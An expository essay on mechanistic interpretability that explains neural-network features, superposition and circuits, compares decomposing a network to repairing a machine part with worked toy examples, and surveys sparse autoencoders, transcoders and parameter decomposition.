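# Decomposing neural networks into circuits, and the comparison with replacing a damaged part

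## Neural networks, components and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the name. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that he wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. People now use the term loosely, sometimes for any research that looks inside a model and sometimes for one particular community of researchers. In the strict sense, a mechanistic explanation is a causal account of how steps inside the network turn its input into its output. This sense matters to anyone hoping to repair a network by changing a part, since a part that is active whenever a fault appears may play no role in causing it.

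### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For a ReLU neuron with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, the inputs 1, 0 and 2 give a total of 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the activation is 2. The inputs 0, 1 and 0 give a total of −2, so the activation is 0.

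After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. Neurons that operate in parallel form a layer, and one layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons form a vector, a list of *d* numbers that represents a point in *d*-dimensional space. Researchers often study directions in this space, which are fixed mixtures of neurons, as well as individual neurons.

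### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more, each with an attention layer and a feedforward layer (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A last matrix turns the final vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

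The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no computing itself and all layers communicate through it. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, so researchers can separate it into those contributions. However, the stream carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. A feedforward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

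Attention heads carry information from one position to another. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector at "it" needs something from "chicken" or "road", and a head can fetch it. The head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query vector $q_i$ at the current position and, at that position and every earlier one, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then computes

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

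where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, the $\alpha_{ij}$ are the scores rescaled to be positive and add up to 1, and $W_O$ is a matrix that fits the result back into the stream. The queries and keys settle where the head looks. The values and $W_O$ settle what it copies. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can study the two separately, and that the split has a visible cost. In a model with a single attention layer, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The word before the gap to be filled ("in" or "at") affects only how strongly the head looks back at "keep", and what the head then copies depends on "keep" alone. From outside, "keep in bay" looks like a random slip. The weights explain it.

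The feedforward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get the inputs to a wider layer of neurons, applies ReLU or a similar function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width: $\text{FFN}(x) = \text{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$. The original transformer had a stream of 512 dimensions, eight heads per layer and 2,048 neurons in each feedforward layer. Elhage and colleagues left feedforward layers out of most of their 2021 analysis and reported much less success with them. Later tools such as transcoders, which are sparser imitations of these layers, were meant to narrow that gap.

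A language model is trained to predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the same textbook's chapter on language models, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might put a probability of 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Training averages this loss over many tokens and repeatedly adjusts all the weights to lower the average. Interpretability researchers also use the average loss to measure damage, by removing a part of the model and seeing how far the loss rises. Because it is an average, removing a part that matters only to some rare behaviour can leave it almost unchanged.

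### Features and circuits

The programme of analysing a neural network part by part began with *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (March 2020). It proposed studying the individual neurons and even the individual weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier, much as biologists had come to study cells. The essay made three claims and called them speculative.

The essay's opening claim is that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can study and understand them rigorously. Its glossary defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input and corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. The simplest case is a single neuron. A meaningful feature responds to a property that a person could put into words, such as a floppy ear. InceptionV1, for instance, has a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels,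 each at a different orientation.

The next claim is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them. For example, each curve detector draws on simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an earlier detector with a matching orientation are strongly positive at each point along the curve, so they trace a curve when laid out as an image. The weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. Later researchers widened the term to include sets of attention heads, or of any other components into which they have divided a model, provided that the components and their connections together carry out one behaviour.

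Finally, the essay proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four vision networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but they called this evidence anecdotal. If the claim were false, they thought circuits research could continue but would have to focus on a few important models, because findings about one network would help little with the next.

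These claims were not equally well supported. There was already good evidence that some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to things a person can name. The claim that such features are the units that make up neural networks in general goes much further, and many researchers doubted it. They argued that image networks rely mostly on texture and local patterns, and that people had misread the neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning. The essay itself gave reason for caution by comparing its claims with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

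### Why training leaves no parts list

Engineers choose a network's architecture, so they know where every neuron and head sits, but they do not choose what each one does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Training lowers the loss, and the loss does not favour giving each neuron a single job.

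Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three shared some subtle property, and found that the neuron responded separately to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. They also make repairs risky, because adjusting a neuron to change how the network responds to cars also affects how it responds to cats.

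The same network contains a clue to how this happens. One of its layers has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such detector, and the car feature is spread over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs fewer neurons. Storing more features than there are neurons or dimensions is called superposition.

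*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with colours. In its example, a layer with two neurons must store amounts of red, green and blue. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−½, √3/2) and blue (−½, −√3/2), which makes three arrows spread evenly around a circle. The layer stores a colour by adding up the arrows in proportion to the amounts. To read the colour back, the network measures how far the stored point lies along each arrow, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

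| Amounts of red, green, blue | Stored point | Amounts read back |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 (green) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 (yellow) | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| ⅓, 0, 0 (dark red) | (0.33, 0) | ⅓, 0, 0 |
| 1, ⅔, ⅔ (salmon) | (0.33, 0) | ⅓, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 (white) | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single colour perfectly. With two, it recovers the right colours but at the wrong strength. With all three present, white vanishes and salmon becomes indistinguishable from dark red. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active together, a condition called sparsity. Neither neuron has a meaning of its own here, since the first, for example, goes up with red and down with both green and blue.

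Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition*, as their main finding, that a network will learn such a scheme unprompted. They trained a tiny model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only the two most important features, however sparse the data.

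It is less clear how far this carries over to large models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the arithmetic can work at scale if features are either on or off and come on at random. A layer of *d* neurons holding *n* well-spread features can then almost always recover which ones are on, as long as the number that are on is at most on the order of *d*/log *n*. They also consider the evidence for superposition in real networks ample, but Sharkey and colleagues think it is unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally right or just useful to work with. Either way, neurons are poor candidates for the parts that a repair would replace.

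Superposition also makes it harder to define a feature. If features need not line up with neurons, the definition needs another way to distinguish them from arbitrary mixtures. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it would include a car-and-cat detector. The 2022 toy-model paper treats a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote its own neuron, but nobody can check this directly. For most purposes, researchers use a looser definition, a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction. Sharkey and colleagues note that some features have since turned out to need more than one dimension.

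### Networks as compiled programs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah compared a neural network to a compiled program without its readable source code. The weights correspond to the program's binary instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, and the activations to the contents of memory. A neuron or a feature direction corresponds to a variable. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless without knowing what x and y stand for, and a weight is likewise meaningless without knowing what it connects. Someone reverse engineering a program must therefore work out how its memory divides into variables before they can understand its instructions. Olah considers working out how a network's activations divide in the same way to be arguably the central task.

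Reverse engineering a neural network means using its weights and activations to recover a description of its computation that a person can follow, as a programmer might turn a binary back into readable code. This is attractive because there are far too many possible inputs to test, while the weights are a finite description that covers them all, if someone can read it. Olah expected the job to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. It may well be harder, because a compiled program usually began as source code written by a person, and a network did not.

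Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for understanding a neural network, which they say also apply to an engine or a piece of software. Researchers divide the network into simpler components, describe what each component does and how the components interact, and then check whether the descriptions are true. When a check fails, the description may be wrong, or the network may have been divided in the wrong way. For example, a description of a neuron may fail because researchers misidentified its function or because the neuron doesn't have a single function.

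## What repairing a machine requires, and what carries over to a network

When a car's water pump fails, a mechanic can fit one from another manufacturer, and the engine will stay cool even if the new pump's impeller has a different shape. The repair relies on four things. The old pump has a boundary, so it comes off whole once the mechanic undoes some bolts and hoses. A person can describe its job, moving coolant round the engine at a certain rate, without mentioning that particular pump. It connects to the rest of the engine at a known interface, made up of the bolt holes, the hoses and the drive pulley. And a new part that does the same job gets the engine running as before. We can ask whether the parts of a network meet the same four conditions.

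| What the mechanic relies on | The matching question about a network |
|---|---|
| A boundary | Is there a set of neurons, heads, features or weights that a researcher can take out without cutting something else in half? |
| A job that does not depend on the piece | Can a person describe what the component does on every input, precisely enough to build something else that does it? |
| A known interface | Which values does the component read, which later components use its output, and on what scale? |
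| Restoration | With the new piece in place, does the network behave as it did before, including on inputs that nobody looked at when writing the description? |

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, set nearly the same standard for brains. By this standard, someone understands a brain region when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it. They drew on Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), which they read as arguing that understanding a system means being able to fix it. The comparison has also come up for language models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What would it mean to understand how a large language model works?* described visiting a railway museum where the engineers could replace any part of a locomotive with one they had made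 themselves. The commenter then went home and wondered which household devices they could repair that way, without ordering the part.

Ordering a part is much easier than making one, because the mechanic needs to know only which piece has failed. The equivalent for a network is to restore the original weights from an undamaged copy, which always works and requires no understanding of what the weights do. A successful repair is therefore evidence of understanding only if someone built the new piece from a description of what the old one did.

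### A two-neuron network repaired by hand

A network that computes the absolute value of a number is small enough to repair on paper. It needs two ReLU neurons:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The first neuron, P, is active on positive inputs, and the other, N, is active on negative ones. The table gives their activations, the network's output, and the output after two changes to P.

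| Input | P | N | Output | Output with P removed | Output with P replaced by a plain wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Removing P (setting it to zero) breaks the network on every positive input and on no others. Someone who tested only negative inputs would conclude that P does nothing.

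Now suppose P's weights are lost and the repairer has only a note that P "passes positive numbers". The repairer writes a short program that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and connects it where P was. The network again gives the right answer for every number, because the program and the neuron compute the same function.

But the note was incomplete, because a plain wire that passes every number also passes positive numbers. As the last column shows, fitting the wire corrects the output for every input that had failed, but makes it wrong for every negative input, where it had been right. The repairer therefore has to check the inputs that the fault didn't affect as well as those it did.

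The note also leaves out the scale. If training had doubled P's incoming weight and halved its outgoing weight, the network would behave exactly as before, since ½ReLU(2x) = ReLU(x). But the repairer's program would feed into an outgoing weight of ½, so an input of 2 would give 1 instead of 2. The program would do the right job but wouldn't fit the rest of the network, like a replacement pump whose outlet is too narrow for the hose.

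A different network computes the same function:

$$|x| = x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Here the input travels straight to the output along a shortcut, much as the residual stream carries a vector past a layer, and N is the only neuron, with an outgoing weight of 2. On an input of −3, the shortcut contributes −3 and the neuron contributes 6, so the output is 3. The two networks give the same output for every input, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish them. However, their parts are not interchangeable. If someone replaces the shortcut with a working P from the two-neuron network, an input of −3 gives 6 instead of 3. Removing N also damages the two networks differently. On an input of −3, the two-neuron network then outputs 0, while the shortcut network outputs −3.

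There are infinitely many such networks, since for any number *a*

$$|x| = ax + (1-a)\,\text{ReLU}(x) + (1+a)\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Setting *a* to 0 gives the two-neuron network and setting it to 1 gives the shortcut network, so behaviour alone does not determine the parts. In this toy case, reading three or four weights is enough to identify them. The weights of a trained network are just as accessible but far harder to interpret, and even extensive testing can fail to rule out rival explanations.

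### Systems that come apart

Whether a system has parts with boundaries is partly a matter of degree. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

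His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Simon made a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles. When he grouped the cubicles by room, all the large entries fell into square blocks along the diagonal, with small entries or zeros everywhere else. Once the cubicles within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building. For a repairer, this means that a room's interface is a single number, its average temperature. Rearranging the cubicles inside a room would affect the neighbouring rooms only by changing that average.

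Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems have this property. He thought it common in nature because systems with stable intermediate pieces are the ones that have time to evolve, and he illustrated this with two watchmakers. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and both have to stop when the phone rings, which makes any unfinished assembly fall apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one go. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins these ten at a time until the watch is complete. If the chance of an interruption is 1% each time a part is added, Tempus finishes only about 44 watches in every million attempts and takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

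This argument probably does not carry over to networks. All of a network's weights are there from the start of training, and each step adjusts them together, so there is no partly assembled network that could fall apart because it was badly modular. The residual stream also makes the argument harder to apply, because it connects each layer to all the later ones. Simon met a similar problem in economics, where most industries interact strongly with only a few others but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them, and he had to modify his account.

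He also suggested that complex systems that are not hierarchic "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", since following them would take more memory and calculation than people have. He could not say how far the world is hierarchic and how far it only appears so because people fail to notice the parts that are not. Similarly, the neat circuits found in a network may be typical of it, or may just be the ones that were possible to find.

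Olah puts less weight on modularity, which he thinks makes a program easier to understand but is not necessary for understanding it. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but he finds the thought of a program whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". If he is right, the boundaries between features matter most in a network, and it matters less whether the features group into blocks like Simon's rooms.

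### Learning by breaking things

Removing a machine's parts one at a time can teach little about what they do, even when the parts are clear. Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, illustrated this with a broken transistor radio that had about a hundred components. He imagined how biologists would try to repair it if they knew only that it was a box that should play music.

They would buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and pull them out one by one, or shoot the radios with metal pellets and see which ones failed. Someone would find that the music stops without a certain long extendable object, and name it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would find that the radio works without that object but needs a graphite one, and name this the Really Important Component. Each would be right about their own radios, and the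 dispute would last until somebody noticed the switch that sets which component the radio uses. In a network the input can act as that switch, as when P is indispensable on positive numbers but useless on negative ones.

Lazebnik allowed that this approach sometimes leads to a repair. If a part is red in working radios but black and burnt-smelling in the broken one, replacing it with a red one will probably fix the radio, even though nobody has learned what the part does. Kamoun (2017) replied in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* that this ignorance need not be much of an obstacle, because biologists can edit an organism's genome without understanding the organism deeply. Similarly, developers who retrain a model to remove a fault may well succeed, but their success is little evidence that they know which component caused it.

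Lazebnik's hard case is a radio with several components out of tune. They look the same as in a working radio and have the same connections, so neither cataloguing the parts nor removing them would reveal the problem. Another of Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each, illustrates the difficulty. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Someone retuning a radio by ear, with several parts wrong at once, is like the burglar without the clicks. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the correct value for each component, so each can be checked separately. A network consists almost entirely of tunable parts, and nobody has a list of their correct values.

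Lazebnik's radio was a joke with a serious purpose, and he conceded that he might have exaggerated. Jonas and Kording carried out an actual experiment of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip and worked out its complete wiring, so Jonas and Kording could use a simulation of all 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, so that it stayed switched on, and recorded whether each game still drew its first frame.

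| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Removing any one of 186 transistors stopped only a single game. These transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. A transistor will look that way if, for example, only Donkey Kong needs its circuit before the first frame appears. With another set of games, or a test that ran past the first frame, the list would probably change. The removals do show that a game depends on a transistor under the test conditions, but the name of the game that failed doesn't describe the transistor's function.

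The kind of damage also matters, because a transistor stuck "on" still sends a signal, and some of the failures may come from that false signal rather than a missing one. Jonas and Kording thought the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, because a failure would then have pointed to that operation.

Observing the transistors worked no better than disabling them. Jonas and Kording showed five examples whose switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though they knew that none of the five was directly involved in setting the brightness. Similarly, a neuron that is active whenever a picture contains a car might not be directly involved in recognizing the car.

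By contrast, an engineer who understands the chip can name its modules, locate each one on the chip and state how its outputs depend on its inputs. A one-bit adder takes two bits and returns their sum and a carry, so 1 and 1 give a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. Anyone with that description can build the adder from a different arrangement of gates and fit it in place of the original. The removal experiment did not provide enough information to do this for even one transistor. An earlier parable, Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), describes a similar failure with larger parts. A neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with no picture all have damaged video cards, but still does not know how a video card works.

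### What philosophers require of a component

Since the 1990s, philosophers of science have tried to define what makes something a component of a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), much of this work goes back to William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's book *Discovering Complexity* (1993). The book describes two strategies that scientists use to reverse engineer a system. Decomposition breaks the system's overall behaviour into simpler operations, and localization assigns those operations to particular parts. Localization is a working assumption that scientists sometimes have to give up, because a component can be spread out and need not match any object with visible edges. A feature stored across many neurons could therefore count as a component.

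Others require more of a part. Stuart Glennan held in 1996 that it should be possible in principle to remove a part from its mechanism and study it elsewhere. James Woodward required that each component's behaviour be able to change independently of the others. Both conditions are close to what a mechanic needs, but the encyclopedia suggests that Glennan's may be too strict for some short-lived parts in biochemistry.

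Carl Craver's account stays closest to experimental practice. Craver, Glennan and Povich explain in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) that to identify something as a component in a system's behaviour, it is enough to show that it is part of the system, that some change to its activity changes the behaviour, and that some change to the behaviour changes its activity. In their example, a roundworm backs away when something touches its head. Certain sensory neurons are components of this behaviour, while other parts of the worm are not. Critics objected that a whole and its parts cannot cause changes in one another because they are not separate things. Craver and his co-authors replied that such experiments actually test whether the part lies on the causal path between the input (the touch) and the output (the retreat).

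In the two-neuron network, P easily passes Craver's test, because setting it to zero changes the output on positive inputs, and switching the input from negative to positive changes P. A transistor could also pass if disabling it stops Donkey Kong and starting Donkey Kong changes the transistor's activity. This is consistent with Craver's account, which defines components relative to one behaviour without claiming that the behaviour is the component's own job. A part can therefore meet the philosophers' standard even when the mechanic doesn't know what to build as a replacement.

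Philosophers also distinguish between a model of how a mechanism could produce a behaviour and a model of how it actually does. The formula for the shortcut network describes one way a machine could compute |x|, but it is false as a description of how the two-neuron network does so.

### Where networks are easier to work on, and where harder

A network is in several respects easier to experiment on than any engine. Researchers can make as many exact copies as they like, whereas Lazebnik's biologists had radios that only appeared to be identical. Researchers can also read every activation without disturbing it, set any activation to any value, and rerun the same input with one thing changed. If they damage the network, they can restore it completely by reloading the weights.

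However, Jonas and Kording had complete access to their simulated chip. They had its full wiring diagram, and the simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, covering every wire and transistor. The standard methods of neuroscience still failed to recover how the chip worked. Complete access makes good experiments possible, but researchers still have to work out which ones to run and how to interpret them.

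Jonas and Kording could recognise their failure because people designed the 6502 and textbooks explain how such processors work. Nobody has a design for a trained network, so if an interpretability researcher reported the equivalent of a Donkey Kong transistor, there would be no textbook to check the claim against. Small networks with a known solution can partly fill this gap, much as Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists test their methods on a processor first.

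Another difficulty is that training fits the parts to one another. An engineer designs a pump to a specification with tolerances, so any pump within them will work. Training adjusts each weight to suit the others, so one component can end up correcting another's error. Suppose that P outputs 1.1 times its input on positive numbers and that a third neuron subtracts the extra tenth. The network's output is still exact. If a repairer replaces P with a clean version that "passes positive numbers", the network will output 1.8 for an input of 2, even though the substitute does that job better than P did. Either the description of P was wrong, or the right part to describe was P together with the neuron that corrects it.

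Networks can also contain spare parts. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers have found models with many independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing, and models that use different procedures for slight variations of one task. In some cases, when researchers switched off one component, others changed their behaviour to take over its function. If a car had a reserve pump that started whenever the main one stopped, it would mislead a mechanic who tested parts by removing them, but the mechanic could find the reserve pump in the car's manual, which a network doesn't have.

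## Choosing the parts into which a network is divided

### Neurons and attention heads

The easiest starting points are the neurons and attention heads that engineers built into the network. Each has its own rows and columns in the weight matrices, so a researcher can switch one off without changing the others' weights. Many early researchers assumed that neurons were also the right units. This assumption followed the neuron doctrine, the view in neuroscience that the single nerve cell is the working unit of the nervous system.

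Polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, count against this assumption. Sharkey and colleagues note that brains have such neurons too, and that attention heads can be just as polysemantic. Experiments that edit one layer at a time suggest that whole layers are too coarse, and some features may be spread over several layers.

A head may also do only part of a job. Many language models have a previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer language model and looked for this head. The best-scoring head was in the second layer and gave the previous token about 60% of its attention, but other heads in the same layer also attended to that token substantially. Someone who replaced the best-scoring head with a perfect copy of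 its previous-token behaviour would have replaced only part of the mechanism, and would have lost whatever the head does with the other 40% of its attention.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition stores features as directions that no single neuron matches, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the activations of one layer while the model itself stays fixed. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

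$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

where σ is ReLU or a function that keeps only the few largest entries, and *f* is usually much longer than *x*. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards *x* while keeping nearly every entry of *f* at zero. A common way is to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ∑|fᵢ|, where λ sets the price of an active entry. Each entry of *f* is then a candidate feature, and its column in $W_d$ is the direction in which the network would be storing it.

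For the two-neuron layer that stores red, green and blue, the natural autoencoder has three features, one for each arrow. If we add a fourth feature but let only one be active at a time, the autoencoder can use the new one for yellow, with the direction (0.5, 0.87). The original autoencoder needed two features for yellow and reconstructed it at half strength, while the new feature recovers it exactly on its own. This is a clear improvement by the measure used in training. But the layer stores only amounts of red, green and blue, so the yellow feature is part of the autoencoder and not of the network.

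A related problem in real models is feature splitting. When researchers give an autoencoder more features, one broad feature can be replaced by several narrow ones, each for a particular context. In the extreme case, every training example would have its own feature.

Even very large autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result in which researchers replaced the activations of a single GPT-4 layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The autoencoder had 16 million features, but the model then predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. A perfect autoencoder would still describe only what a layer holds, not how the next layer computes with it.

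### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It takes the input of a feedforward layer and has to produce that layer's output:

$$z = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad T(x) = W_d z + b_d, \qquad \text{minimise } \|\text{FFN}(x) - T(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

This is nearly the formula of the feedforward layer, but wider and with few entries of *z* active at once. The new target makes causes easier to trace. To follow an autoencoder feature through a feedforward layer, a researcher must account for every original neuron it affects. A transcoder feature reads one direction and writes another, so its direct effect on a later feature follows from the two features' weights.

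In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and helps to build the output of that feedforward layer and of every later one:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{k \to \ell} z_k + b_\ell$$

Training minimises the error at all layers together, again with a penalty on active features. If a model carries out one step over several layers, a single cross-layer feature can represent the whole step.

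The main objection from Bushnaq and colleagues is that a transcoder differs in structure from the layer it imitates. It has more units, and often a different nonlinearity, so it can compute things that the layer cannot. It may therefore produce the right output through a computation that the model never performs, just as the two networks computed |x| in different ways. A transcoder feature also doesn't correspond to any particular set of the model's own weights, so someone repairing the model can't use it to find which weights to change. Transcoders cover only the feedforward layers, and researchers have struggled to find a similar method that divides attention as well.

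Feature splitting affects transcoders too. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some with about 4,000 features and others with about 32,000 on their four-layer model. The number of features in use grew almost in step with the number available, so the number of parts they found depended largely on how many they had allowed for. In the smaller single-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in the larger one.

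### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. (A network's parameters are its weights and biases.) It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices and looks for a sum in which any one input needs only a few of them. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = 2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

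On the input (1, 1), the first piece gives the full output, (4, 4), and the second gives zero. On (1, −1), the second piece gives the full output and the first gives zero. If the layer only receives multiples of these two inputs, each input needs only one piece. The matrix could also be split into its two rows, but then each input would need both pieces. Which division is better depends on the inputs the layer receives as well as on the matrix.

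Each piece here is a column times a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. In general,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

where piece *c* reads the direction $V_c$ from its input and writes the direction $U_c$ to its output. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pieces subcomponents, because a full component might combine several from different matrices. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. They train the pieces to have four properties.

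| Property | What it requires | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sums to the weights | The pieces add up to the original matrix | A penalty on the squared difference, plus a leftover piece that makes the sum exact |
| Minimal | Any one input needs as few pieces as possible | A penalty on the pieces' importance scores |
| Mechanistically faithful | Any set of pieces that includes the needed ones gives the original output | Penalties on changes in output, under random removals and under the most damaging removals a search can find |
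| Simple | Each piece contains as little machinery as possible | The rank-one form, plus an extra penalty on pieces that many inputs need |

In circuit research, faithfulness usually means how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's output when researchers ablate everything else, meaning they remove its contribution. Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter because it requires the output to be preserved when researchers ablate any selection of the unneeded pieces, not just all of them at once.

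The method reached this form in its third version. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, relied on estimates of how much each component affects the output, called attributions. Each component was as large as the whole model, so memory ran out quickly. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced the rank-one pieces and a trained function that predicts which pieces an input needs. It checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the other pieces. Both versions worked mainly on toy models. On language models, the team found that even when the random checks went well, a deliberate search could find removals that left the output worse than random. The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds that search to the training, along with the penalty on frequent use.

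For each piece and each token position, a separate network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The piece then runs at a strength

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 always runs at full strength, while one with importance 0 can run at any strength from nothing to full, depending on *r*. One training penalty uses random values of *r*, and another uses values adjusted step by step to change the output as much as possible. Both penalties use the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree.

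If $s_c$ stands for the sum of $g^p$ for piece *c* over all the positions in a batch of text, the whole training loss is

$$\beta_1 L_{\text{search}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \big[\beta_3\, s_c + \beta_4\, s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)\big] + \beta_5 L_{\text{difference}}$$

where *N* is the number of positions. The power *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings $s_c$ closer to a simple count of the positions that need the piece.

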